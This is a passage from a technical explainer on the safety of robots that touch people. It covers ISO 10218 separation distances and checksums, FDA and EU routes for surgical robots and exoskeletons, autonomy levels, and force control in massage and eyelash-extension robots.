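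A more serious objection is that the class describes the arm without a tool. An integrator may fit a tool with an edge of 0.1 cm², so that a force of 50 N produces a pressure of 500 N/cm², well above any limit for the hand. The integrator may then need a protective stop at PL d, but the robot's own stop achieves only PL b. Ferraro and colleagues show that if this stop works in series with a better one in the gripper, the combination still reaches only PL b when the individual failure rates are unknown. Replacing the robot's circuits may not be practical, so the integrator would probably add a separate safety device outside the robot, which could easily cost as much as the integrator saved on the arm.

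The class makes sense for a weak arm that moves light, rounded objects. Ferraro and colleagues would like the standard to also define low-risk uses that are safe by design, which would help buyers more than a label on the arm does.

The new edition also gives makers of Class II robots more freedom. The old one required a category 3 structure or its SIL equivalent. According to Ferraro and colleagues, makers may now use a tested single channel instead if the function has fewer than 443 dangerous failures per billion hours. The example budget of 306 would meet this limit. The change is reasonable for random faults, but it makes the function depend more on the test working and on the failure data being accurate.

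### How conventional sensors detect people

A light curtain is a row of parallel infrared beams between two posts. When a hand or body interrupts a beam, the curtain signals the robot to stop. It can't distinguish a person from a cardboard box, but it doesn't need to, because it signals a stop for either. The curtain that Ding and colleagues used responds in 11 milliseconds.

A laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane and measures the distance to whatever it hits. The integrator draws two areas on the plane, an outer warning field and an inner protective field. In the installations described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot slows in proportion to the person's distance once they enter the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field. If the fields end 2.0 and 1.2 metres from the robot, the robot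 moves at half speed when a person is 1.6 metres away. A scanner at shin height can miss an arm that reaches over the plane, so the integrator has to add a margin for reach.

Three-dimensional cameras monitor a volume instead of a plane. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* that a 2022 technical specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3, has enabled manufacturers to offer certified systems that track people in real time. In their own experiments, they tracked 18 points on the body with a ZED 2, a general-purpose stereo camera, and checked the operator's position with a second sensor that combines radar and a camera.

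A certificate for any of these devices shows only that the device detects a test object of a stated size, within a stated range and time, and signals a stop when it detects an internal fault. It doesn't show that the integrator mounted the device in the right place or that the robot can stop in time. For the example robot, a certified camera could establish that something has entered the space around the arm, but the certificate would not cover the learned body model that classifies the object as a hand or a head. That model's errors are systematic, so they can't be counted in a failure-rate budget.

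### How far away the person must be

Speed and separation monitoring works only if the robot starts to brake early enough. Hartmann and colleagues report that the formula for the required distance is now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, a mandatory part of the standard. It adds up everything that can close the gap before the robot stands still:

S = v_person × (t_reaction + t_stop) + v_robot × t_reaction + braking distance + allowances

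Suppose a person walks towards the example robot at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The robot moves on before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
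| The robot brakes | | 0.15 |
| Allowances for reach and position errors | | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.19 |

The allowances are mostly for error in measuring the person's position. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* puts the typical error in a robot's own position at 0.1 millimetres, which is negligible, whereas a sensor's estimate of a person's position may be off by several centimetres.

Delay increases the required distance because the person and the robot both keep moving. If the camera system takes another 0.2 seconds to process each image, the person covers an extra 0.32 metres and the robot an extra 0.20, so the required distance rises by 0.52 metres to 1.71. A maker who replaces a scanner with a more informative camera that is this much slower needs about half a metre more space on the factory floor.

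Slowing the robot reduces the required distance. At 0.5 metres per second with the same deceleration, the arm stops in half the time and the distance falls to about 0.79 metres. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot that applies this relationship, recalculating the distance around each part of its arm every 0.1 seconds. Safety monitoring added 11% to its production time compared with running without interruptions.

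The person's assumed speed matters just as much. ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, sets it at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. At the reaching speed, the example distance becomes 1.35 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small, which would reduce the example distance to 0.87 metres. A small workspace is a weak justification for the lower speed at a bench, where the worker can reach quickly without taking a step.

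Assuming that people always move at a constant worst-case speed also makes the robot stop for people who are slowing down or turning away. In a 15,000-second simulation, Parma and colleagues found that a standard controller completed 41 laps of a handling task. A controller that measured the person's acceleration and could steer around them completed 994, though it strayed far from the planned path. However, safety then depends on the sensor estimating acceleration correctly, and a person who trips may change speed faster than the controller predicts.

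The braking figures need the same scrutiny. Ding and colleagues calculate a worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds for their humanoid, most of which it needs to stop without losing its balance. But their own worst-case figures, including a wireless timeout of up to 192 milliseconds, add up to 1.27 seconds. At walking speed, the robot would travel about a quarter of a metre further in the extra time.

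At the bench, the worker's hands are almost always closer than 1.19 metres, so an arm that stopped at that distance would hardly ever move. The integrator can instead have the arm slow to its permitted contact speed at that distance. Detecting the worker and enforcing the lower speed limit then both become safety functions that need a certified level.

### Keeping the settings as certified

All of this depends on settings that someone can change in seconds. If a technician raises the speed limit for the final descent from 0.15 to 0.5 metres per second, the collision model predicts a force of about 470 newtons on a trapped hand, more than three times the clamping limit. The failure budget stays at 306 because every component still works.

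The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 therefore requires a way to verify safety settings, such as a checksum, a short code that the controller calculates from all the settings. Changing any setting almost certainly changes the code. The integrator can record the code in the test report, and the owner can compare it with the one on the controller after every repair or update. A matching code shows that nobody has altered the settings since the test, but it would also match if the settings were already wrong during the test.

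Checksums guard mainly against mistakes, because an intruder with full access could change a limit and record the new checksum as the approved one. Both parts of the new standard therefore require a cyber threat assessment, which the 2011 edition did not. Hartmann and colleagues report that if the robot maker's assessment finds a threat to safety, the required measures include secure interfaces, user authentication and encrypted communication. Integrators must protect the control system against unauthorised access and tell the owner about firewalls, recovery plans and necessary updates.

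The owner has to install software updates to keep intruders out, but an update may also change the software that controls a tested speed limit or stopping time. The integrator should agree with the owner in advance which updates require a new checksum and which require a new contact test.

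## Getting a medical robot approved

Factory limits on force and pressure are meant to keep robots from hurting anyone, but a surgical robot has to injure patients to treat them, so it would fail a contact test even when cutting gently. If it presses a scalpel against the skin with 1 newton, along an edge 10 millimetres long and 0.01 millimetres wide, the pressure is 1,000 N/cm², more than three times the highest limit for the hand in ISO's table.

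The force limits in the same table are far too high for use inside the body. The table permits 140 newtons on a trapped hand, a force that would tear a bile duct. The Johner Institute therefore advises manufacturers to adapt the limits where a robot touches exposed tissue rather than skin. Rehabilitation robots raise another problem, because stretching a stiff knee may have to hurt a little to be effective.

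*Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) points out that patients, unlike workers, have no safety training and can't move out of the way under anaesthesia. An event that is harmless outside the body can be fatal inside it. Doctors and nurses are trained, though not as robot engineers, so warnings protect patients better than they protect spa customers.

### Weighing risk against benefit

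Makers of medical devices follow the risk management standard ISO 14971. The procedure starts much like the one for machinery, but ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk, so the maker has to choose criteria for it and defend them to whoever reviews the device.

If a risk still exceeds the criteria for acceptable risk and further reduction isn't practicable, the maker may weigh it against the medical benefit. A small chance of nerve damage may be acceptable in a robot that prepares a hip joint for someone who can barely walk, but it wouldn't be in one that gives spa massages. Because this comparison comes last, a large benefit doesn't excuse leaving out a practicable safeguard.

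Some hazards are specific to robots. In a remotely operated system, the surgeon's console and the instruments have separate coordinate systems. If these are misaligned, the surgeon may push forwards and see the instrument move sideways. The Johner Institute recommends separate force and speed limits for each direction the robot can move in, and expects safety-critical decisions to need more than one monitoring channel.

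Keeping a human in control might add risk when a robot outperforms people. For example, if a robot could respond to sudden bleeding faster than a surgeon, waiting for the surgeon's approval might endanger the patient. The maker would have to justify requiring human control as carefully as letting the robot act alone.

### Basic safety and essential performance

IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, sets separate requirements for basic safety and essential performance. Basic safety means that physical hazards, such as electric shock, heat or moving parts, pose no unacceptable risk in normal use or after a single fault. Essential performance is a clinical function whose loss or deterioration would create an unacceptable risk.

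A surgical robot can lose essential performance without losing basic safety. If the video from inside the patient freezes for two seconds, no part gives a shock, burns anyone or moves by itself, but the surgeon is cutting while looking at an outdated image.

IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots. Under its two essential performance requirements, neither a loss of information needed for the surgery nor a loss of control over the instrument's motion may create an unacceptable risk (IEC, 2019). The standard applies only if the instrument enters the body. Chinzei gives the example of a device that realigns a broken bone, which is covered if the surgeon attaches it with screws but not if it grips the skin. The standard therefore does not cover the example robot, which only presses on the back.

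The standard deals with unintended motion partly through supervision. IEC 60601-1 accepts an operator who continuously watches a moving part and can react as protection against trapping. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon is watching the video and can't see the robot's arms outside the patient, so IEC 80601-2-77 lets an assistant or nurse watch them.

A surgical robot also needs a protective stop, which either a person or the control system can trigger. The stop halts the robot's motion but leaves it able to resume, and can also switch off the energy supply to a cutting instrument. The standard includes equations for stopping performance and minimum distances because small delays matter. At 50 millimetres per second, a third of the example robot's limit for a trapped hand, an instrument travels a centimetre in 0.2 seconds, far enough to go through the wall of an artery.

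IEC 60601-1 requires a way to release the patient quickly and safely after a breakdown, a power failure or an emergency stop. If a surgical robot's grasper stops while closed on the bowel, pulling the arm back would tear the tissue, so staff need a way to open the jaws first, even without power.

Other requirements cover hazards in the crowded operating room, where current from an electrical cutting tool can leak into the robot or disturb its controls, and a sterile cover can make the arm overheat. But the 2019 edition has no test methods for accuracy and no requirements specific to image guidance or autonomy. Chinzei, who led the working group, wrote that the field needed more experience before such rules became mandatory. EVS's *prEN IEC 80601-2-77:2026* (2026) shows that a revision has reached the stage of a committee draft for voting.

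Rehabilitation robots have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-78. It applies to robots that physically interact with patients whose movement is impaired, and the covered uses include physical therapy to reduce pain (IEC, 2024). The clinic version of the example robot may fall under it if the back injury limits the patient's movement.

Pressure on the patient can be the treatment in rehabilitation, while in surgery it is mostly a side effect. IEC 80601-2-78 calls the part of a rehabilitation robot that actively controls this interaction an "actuated applied part". It may regulate position, force or the limb's resistance to movement. As with a humanoid, cutting the power can be dangerous, because the wearer of a powered exoskeleton falls if its knees go limp. Under the standard, an emergency stop is a last resort that a person triggers by hand. The robot must not restart automatically afterwards,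 but the stop doesn't have to remove all power.

### A surgical robot and an exoskeleton at the FDA

The FDA has three main routes to market for devices that need its review:

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already legally on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device, known as the predicate |
| De Novo | No suitable predicate exists, and the risk is low or moderate | That general rules and any special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
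| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III, the highest risk class | Safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials |

Moon Surgical's Maestro took the 510(k) route. It has arms that hold instruments and the laparoscope, the camera used in keyhole surgery. The surgeon pushes an arm into position, and it stays there. An AI feature, ScoPilot, steers the laparoscope by following the surgeon's instruments, according to Medical Device Developments.

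Maestro's 2025 clearance used an earlier Maestro as its predicate. Innolitics, which summarizes FDA clearances, reports that the company was adding Wi-Fi and 5G so the robot could send out its logs, and a plan for future changes to ScoPilot. The public documents therefore mostly cover what was new, and a reader who wants the evidence for the whole robot has to work back through earlier clearances.

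Much larger systems go through the same route. In the da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, instruments inside the patient follow the movements of a surgeon at a console. The FDA received a submission for the da Vinci SP on 1 July 2025 and found the robot substantially equivalent to a legally marketed device on 2 December (FDA, 2025). The agency classifies it under its regulation for endoscopes and their accessories.

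The ReWalk exoskeleton, which helps paralysed people walk, had no predicate. Its maker, Argo Medical Technologies, asked for a new classification in June 2013 and received a De Novo decision a year later. A February 2015 order then placed all powered exoskeletons in Class II with special controls (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Says it Will Regulate Robotic Exoskeletons*). Ekso Bionics, a competitor, believed its own suit was exempt from review until the FDA asked for a 510(k).

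The FDA's main concerns were falls, battery failure, malfunction and reactions to the materials. It also named bruising, changes in heart rate and blood pressure, and mistakes by users. The special controls in the resulting regulation, 21 CFR 890.3480, answer these risks fairly directly. They call for:

- bench tests of durability, batteries and the manual override
- software validation and a hazard analysis
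- clinical testing under the proposed level of supervision, on representative terrain and obstacles
- training for the wearer, a companion and the clinician

The FDA cited clinical data from 30 participants in its ReWalk announcement. That is enough to find common problems, but probably not a fall that happens once in a thousand outings. Later exoskeletons can use the 510(k) route with ReWalk as a predicate, but must still meet the special controls. The example robot might follow ReWalk's path if the FDA found no comparable camera-guided therapy arm on the market.

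Neither robot needed premarket approval. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) report in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* that the FDA regulates all surgical robots as Class II, following a precedent set in 1993 by AESOP, an arm that held an endoscope.

### Notified bodies in Europe

In Europe, for all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker hires a notified body, which audits its quality system, reviews the technical file and issues the certificate. No central agency approves devices as the FDA does in the United States. Surgical robots typically fall into Class IIb or III, the two highest of the four classes under the Medical Device Regulation, according to the Johner Institute. If a robot has an AI component, the EU's AI Act also applies.

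The EU's medical device regulation requires a clinical evaluation for every device. A maker may rely on data from an equivalent device, but the two must match closely in their clinical, biological and technical characteristics, including their software algorithms. In the United States, a device submitted through the 510(k) process may use different technology from its predicate, the already marketed device it is compared with, if it is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A robot with a new learned planner could therefore rely on an older robot's record more easily in the United States than in Europe, though much depends on the reviewer in both places.

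Clinical trials of surgical robots are expensive and often small. The Johner Institute expects simulation to replace some of the testing, because manufacturers already have complete digital descriptions of their robots. ISO 10218-2 does not allow simulation to replace contact tests in factories. Simulation is also least reliable for soft tissue that stretches and bleeds, which is where surgical robots most need testing.

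### How much the robot decides

Researchers grade surgical robots on a scale of autonomy that runs from 0 to 5. Lee and colleagues applied Levels 1 to 5 to the 49 surgical robots they found in FDA records from 2015 to 2023:

| Level | What the robot does | Robots found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon has set | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
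| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs a procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 | None |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without human involvement | 0 | None |

The other two Level 3 robots take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes the Level 3 systems as able to suture, but none of these three does.

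An August 2026 review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, still found no Level 4 or 5 device in clinical use, though it relied on the same count of 49. By contrast, *Surgery 4.0*, from the same month, places robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4 because the machine removes the tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the settings.

The dispute over a robot's level of autonomy is mostly about which functions to count. An IEC technical report on autonomy considers the functions separately instead of assigning a single number. As *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains, it looks at who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. A bone-milling robot generates a plan and executes it, while the surgeon selects the plan and monitors the result. Whether that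 makes the robot Level 3 or Level 4 depends on how much weight execution gets.

The level doesn't measure risk either. Chinzei stresses that a more autonomous device isn't necessarily more dangerous. A robot that harvests hair by itself can do less damage than a Level 1 robot operating beside the aorta. But autonomy can create new ways to fail, particularly when the operator loses track of what the machine is doing, as has happened in fatal aviation accidents.

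### Learned robots on animal tissue

Research robots have performed much more advanced tasks than cleared robots have. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to do part of a gallbladder removal on organs taken from pigs. The 17-step task was to clip and cut the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body.

The system has two learned models. Every three seconds, a planner processes the latest camera images and produces an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip. The other model turns the instruction into roughly two seconds of movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the training data came from about 17 hours of human operation on 34 pig tissues. According to *ImitateCholec*, which describes the dataset, the researchers deliberately recorded recoveries from mistakes as well as good performances.

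The robot completed all 17 steps on each of eight new gallbladders, correcting its own mistakes without human intervention. In testing, its planner chose the right next step 97% of the time but the right correction only 70% of the time. The robot presumably succeeded despite the wrong corrections because the planner reassessed the scene three seconds later.

The robot operated "without human intervention" except that people loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would. It was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. It did not cut the gallbladder free of the liver, and it did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing. It succeeded in all eight attempts, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could be as high as 31%.

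In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a learned model operate on living rabbits. They attached motion sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. The trained model then controlled two robot arms that operated on four other rabbits, cutting with electric current.

The model completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. Each run took between 15 and 34 seconds, from approaching the appendix to cutting it, and the surgeon didn't touch the instruments. In the fourth, a conventional limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before the model could act, and the team finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

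The surgeon still had to press a key to tell the model which phase the operation had reached. A second model was supposed to recognise the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. The team also didn't trust the main model to switch on the current by itself. It could flow only if the model's signal was strong enough and came twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's interlock allowed it.

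### Changing learned software after clearance

A maker normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits hardware better than a learned model, which the maker may want to retrain several times a year. US law therefore allows a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then carry out the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

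The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. A plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The changes must not alter the device's intended use. In broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, the agency asks makers to describe their training and test data, report performance for different groups of patients, and explain how they will monitor for declining performance after sale.

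FDA cleared a change plan for Maestro's ScoPilot. A plan of this kind could let the company retrain the software on more recordings so that it follows instruments better through smoke, provided the new version passes the agreed tests. It would not cover letting ScoPilot move a grasper that is holding tissue, because the software would then be handling the patient as well as the camera. The da Vinci SP clearance of December 2025 includes no change plan.

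Oddly, the Maestro clearance may let the company release a new version of the software that moves a camera inside a patient without a new submission, though the company needed one to send logs over Wi-Fi. Whether this is defensible depends on how good the tests in the plan are.

The rabbit study shows that a model can become more dangerous even as its prediction error falls. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their model in a simulator before using any on an animal. As they allowed training to alter more of the vision component, the model's prediction error on recorded operations fell from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strayed dangerously from its entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A change plan that accepted updates on prediction error alone would have approved the most dangerous version. The maker has to test the model while it controls a robot,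 because small errors then affect everything it sees and does next.

### Whether similarity is enough

Critics of the 510(k) route say it can bring a new algorithm to patients with little clinical testing. Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 surgical robots came through it and that only 19 of the 49 had clinical data in their public records. They also warn of "predicate creep", in which each device resembles the one before it but the latest may have little in common with the first. The advertising for three robots described AI features that were missing from their FDA summaries. Lee and colleagues did not investigate why, so the reason could be exaggerated marketing as easily as a gap in review.

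The more autonomous robots tended to face more clinical testing. Six of the seven robots at Levels 2 and 3 had clinical data, compared with 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The FDA can ask for such data in a 510(k). Requiring premarket approval for every new algorithm would cost far more and take longer, which would favour large companies and leave small specialties with fewer robots.

The reply also relies on the surgeon, who reviews what a Level 2 or 3 robot proposes before it acts. This review is a real safeguard when the robot presents a complete plan for milling a bone, but it is much weaker for a model like SRT-H, which produces two seconds of movement at a time and leaves the surgeon nothing to approve in advance. Similarity to an older robot may still be good evidence that such a machine's arms, motors and brakes are safe, but the learned model that moves them needs its own clinical testing,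 whichever route the FDA chooses.

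## Limiting force in massage and beauty robots

The maker of a rehabilitation robot has to justify the robot's forces to a regulator or a notified body, but the maker of a spa robot usually doesn't, even though the arm may press just as hard. Factory safety methods don't transfer easily, because a factory arm can stop at the first unexpected touch, while a massage robot has to touch someone to do its job. KUKA, a German company whose arm performs the massage in one such robot, describes acting directly on a person as the "top class" of challenges for safety technology.

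### How a massage robot controls its pressure

*Method and System for Autonomous Body Interaction* (2022), a patent application for a massage robot, describes a chain much like the example robot's:

1. A deep-learning model picks out the body in images from a depth camera.
2. Software fits a model of the body's shape and posture to those data.
3. It aligns an anatomical model with the result, to estimate where the muscles and bones lie.
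4. The client chooses a massage, and the planner turns it into strokes, each with a path and a target force.
5. The controller moves the tool along the path and corrects the movement as the measured force changes.

The cameras record only the body's surface, so the position of every bone is an estimate. The application lets the client correct a badly aligned body map during the massage, which helps if the client can tell that the tool is in the wrong place.

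Engineers call the last step force control. In a simple version, the controller sets the speed at which the tool moves into the body:

v = c × (F_target − F_measured)

The setting c determines how strongly the robot corrects an error. The tool moves in if the measured force is too low, but if the force is too high, v becomes negative and the tool backs away.

Suppose the example robot aims for 60 newtons on the customer's back, and c is 0.5 millimetres per second for each newton of error. In ISO's body model, the back has a stiffness of 35 newtons per millimetre. If the customer breathes in and the back rises 4 millimetres, a tool that stayed in place would press with an extra 140 newtons. With force control, the tool retreats as the back rises, so if the breath takes 1.5 seconds, the extra force is only about 5 newtons.

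A cough is harder to follow. If it lifts the back 5 millimetres in a twentieth of a second, the tool retreats too slowly and the force peaks at about 177 newtons, nearly three times the target. A higher value of c would reduce the peak. But sensors and motors respond late, so a controller that corrects too strongly can make the tool bounce when it passes from soft muscle to bone.

*Autonomous path planning and stabilizing force interaction control for robotic massage* addresses this problem with a controller that adapts to the hardness of the tissue and the movement of the body. It also keeps the tool perpendicular to the skin, which should stop an edge from digging in. *Force Control Based on Mechanical Admittance for Robotic Massages* (2025) tested force control on a collaborative arm with a target of 4 newtons, about the weight of 400 millilitres of water. This test is weak evidence of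 how the control would perform in deep massage, where the forces are many times higher.

Force control also adds a hazard, because the controller responds to a faulty reading as if it were correct. If the example robot's force sensor sticks at zero, the controller keeps pushing the tool in at 30 millimetres per second. The real force rises from 60 newtons to above ISO's 210-newton limit for the back in about 0.14 seconds, too quickly for the customer to press a stop button. The maker therefore needs a second, independent force measurement, or motors too weak to reach a harmful force.

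### What a total-force limit misses

A massage resembles clamping because the table keeps the customer's back from moving away from the tool. The tool's force passes through the torso into the table, and the customer can roll sideways only slowly.

When the robot stops, it has to lift the tool off the customer. If the arm only froze in place, the tool would keep pressing, and the force would rise each time the customer breathed in. The maker also has to decide how the robot will lift the tool in a power cut.

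Even a reliable limit on total force doesn't limit pressure, which depends on what lies under the tool. If a padded head spreads 60 newtons over 10 cm² of muscle, the average pressure is 6 N/cm². Over the bony ridge of the spine, the same head might rest on only 1 cm², raising the average pressure to 60 N/cm². Most of the small control group in Magdeburg felt pain at the lowest lumbar vertebra at pressures of 70 N/cm² or less.

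Bruised tissue may hurt or bleed again at a pressure that the healthy volunteers in the pain studies tolerated. If a pregnant customer is lying face down, the robot can put force on the abdomen without touching it, because when the tool pushes down on the back, the table pushes up on the front of the body with the same extra force.

Makers can keep the tool away from some parts of the body. *Robotic Massage System End Effector Range of Motion and Orientation* (2025), another patent application, describes an exclusion zone around the head and avoidance areas for the spine and shoulder blades. It also limits the tool's angles depending on which surface of the tool touches the client and where on the body.

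The head boundary is more dependable than the spine boundary. A maker can fix the head zone relative to the headrest and enforce it without a camera. The spine moves whenever the client shifts, so its avoidance area has to move with the body model, and a three-centimetre error in the model misplaces the area by three centimetres.

The practical safeguard for people who are bruised or pregnant is to turn them away. Aescape, an American maker of robotic massage tables, tells people not to use its table if they are pregnant or intoxicated, or have a fracture, significant bruises, a herniated disc, recent surgery or a raised risk of blood clots. It asks people with diabetes, bone disease, or spine or nerve conditions to consult a doctor first.

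The list is sensible, but it relies on clients reading it and knowing their own condition. Some people with a blood clot or an early pregnancy don't know it. Cameras are unlikely to find a bruise on the back, because Aescape requires clients to wear a tight garment that helps the system detect the body. A human therapist can ask a follow-up question or notice that a client is drunk, but Aescape sells its sessions as private and self-guided, with "no staff to schedule", and suggests locations as unattended as an ATM vestibule.

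### Aescape and iYU

Aescape's massage table has two robotic arms, and sensors above the client build a 3D model of the body. Aescape's chief executive, Eric Litman, describes the arms as force-sensitive in ASME's *AI and Robotic Massage, Delivered On-Demand*. Clients set the pressure on a screen. Aescape's *Massage Reimagined* lists a pause function and an emergency stop, and Fortune reports that pressing the red button also makes the arms move away, so they don't stay pressed against the client.

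Litman told Fortune that Aescape designed the arms to be strong enough for a great massage but no stronger, and that they "don't have any ability to hurt you". Limiting the arms' strength is the right first safeguard, but to support the claim, the company would have to publish the maximum force an arm can exert when its sensors and software aren't working. The claim is also too broad, since Aescape would have no reason to exclude people with fractures if the arms couldn't hurt anyone.

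Aescape's *Is It Safe to Get a Massage From a Robot?* says yes, citing tests across more than 10,000 sessions but no certificate. Even if nobody was hurt in those sessions, the true injury rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Aescape now reports more than 200,000 sessions at over 150 locations, which at that upper limit would mean about 60 injuries. The larger total would be much better evidence of safety if the company also published the number of injuries.

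The business is growing. Aescape charges $125,000 for a table. Athletech News reports that the company has raised more than $130 million and begun placing tables in the massage studio chain Massage Envy.

The French company Capsix Robotics instead bought an arm that already had a medical certificate, KUKA's LBR Med, for its massage robot, iYU. According to KUKA (2020), the client starts the massage with a remote control, can adjust the pressure and can stop at any time. MTDCNC's *Medical Robotics Revolutionises Automated Wellness Treatments* (2026) shows that Capsix was still promoting iYU in April 2026, and describes a control system that adapts to the client's body and regulates the robot's path and contact force.

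KUKA (2017) had the arm inspected against the general medical standard, IEC 60601-1, through an international scheme in which testing bodies recognise each other's results. With this certificate, Capsix doesn't have to repeat complex tests on the arm, but the certificate doesn't cover the massage head, body scan or massage program that Capsix added. MTDCNC uses the phrase "medical-grade", which buyers could easily mistake for approval of the whole robot.

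KUKA also advertises that a robot built with the arm stops immediately when it detects irregularities such as certain patient movements. This is easier to do in a hair transplant, where the patient should stay still, than in a massage, where the tool moves the body. If Capsix sets the threshold for stopping too low, the massage will keep stopping, but if the threshold is too high, the robot may not stop when the person flinches.

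### Tweezers and glue beside the eye

An eyelash extension is a single artificial lash glued to a natural one. A technician picks it up with sharp tweezers, dips it in adhesive (usually a cyanoacrylate), and holds it against the natural lash until it sticks. Applying a full set can take two hours.

The limits allow almost no force for this work. If the tip of the tweezers has an area of 0.05 square millimetres, ISO's pressure limit for the face, 110 N/cm², permits about 0.055 newtons, roughly the weight of a sheet of office paper. German guidance permits no contact with the eye.

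Luum, a company in California, makes a robot that applies eyelash extensions. Its co-founder, Nathan Harding, is named as an inventor in several patent documents assigned to Wink Robotics. One of them, *Detachable End Effectors for Cosmetics Robotics* (Amundson, Hughes and Harding, 2021), explains why its design does not rely on learned vision for safety. Surgical robots depend on redundant hardware and meticulously reviewed software, which are expensive. The review process also generally rules out machine learning, because it is hard to prove that a learned model will always work. The inventors wanted to use a cheap industrial arm, reusable software and a learned model to find the lashes, so they used mechanical parts to protect the client.

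Magnets hold the tool to the arm. The designer chooses a release force above any load the tool meets in normal work and below any load that could injure the client. The tool comes off if it hits the client's face. A rigid barrier, made of polycarbonate for example, has a gap wide enough for the tool but too narrow for the end of the arm. A second barrier controls how close the face can get. If the arm goes out of control, the tool detaches and the arm hits the barrier.

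The release force depends on friction and the direction of the load, so the inventors recommend measuring it instead of relying on a calculation. The tool has to peel each extension off a taped strip, so a small catch lets it pull harder than it can push. A flexible cable works the gripper, since a stiff connection could hold the joint together when it should separate. The inventors also advise against putting a motor in the detachable part, because the extra mass could shake the tool loose when the arm accelerates.

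*Deformable End Effectors for Cosmetic Robotics* (Amundson, Ford and colleagues, 2019), an earlier application, used tools that bend. The later document presents a magnetic joint as the better option because the designer can set the maximum force more accurately and the tool can stay stiff during normal work.

Mechanical protection matters most when the client moves suddenly. If the tip is 5 millimetres from the eyelid and a sneeze moves the client's head towards it at 0.3 metres per second, they touch in about 17 milliseconds. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second may not have taken its next one by then, and stopping the arm wouldn't prevent contact because the head is moving. A magnetic joint can release on contact without the robot detecting the movement first. If the detached part weighs 5 grams and the arm has an effective mass of 2 kg, the part carries one four-hundredth of the arm's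 kinetic energy at the same speed.

Luum's product appears to follow the same principle. *Time* reports that it uses soft-tipped plastic tools instead of sharp instruments, and that the tools detach before they poke a client. ASME's *8 Gadgets Where Tech Meets Skincare* adds that redundant sensors guard against contact with the eye and that light materials reduce the arm's inertia.

The magnets don't protect the client from glue. If the network places the edge of the eyelid a millimetre too low, the robot may put adhesive on the skin, or even into the eye if the lids part, without pressing hard enough to release the tool. A detached tool may also still hold a lash wet with adhesive. *Eyelid covering and stabilization for automatic eyelash extension* (Harding, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) describes a device that covers and steadies the eyelid, which is a partial remedy because placing the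 lash correctly still depends on vision.

A massage robot can't directly copy the lash robot's magnetic joint. A lash tool needs very little force, so the designer can set the joint to release well below any force that would injure a face. A deep massage needs a force that is harmless to healthy muscle but could displace a broken rib. No single release force suits both cases, so a massage robot depends more on screening clients and on the body model.

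| | Aescape | iYU | Luum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Body scan and force-sensitive arms | Body scan and contact-force control | Cameras and redundant safety sensors |
| Main protection from excessive force | Arms of limited strength | Force control on a medical arm | Soft tools that detach |
| Who can intervene | Client, by pause or emergency stop | Client, by a stop control | Lash artist |
| Evidence beyond company statements | No certificate named on its safety page | Certificate for the arm alone | Patent documents, which explain the design but don't show test results |

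Luum has since introduced a robot that works on both eyes at once. Beauty News Daily's *LUUM's AI-Powered Lash Robot Gets an Upgrade* gives a target of about 33 minutes for a full set, down from 75. Personal Care Insights' *Robots enter the lash studio with Luum's advanced AI application system* reports plans to put it in Ulta Beauty and Nordstrom stores across the United States by the first quarter of 2026. It is unclear how much of that rollout took place.

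### Why hair-transplant robots need clearance

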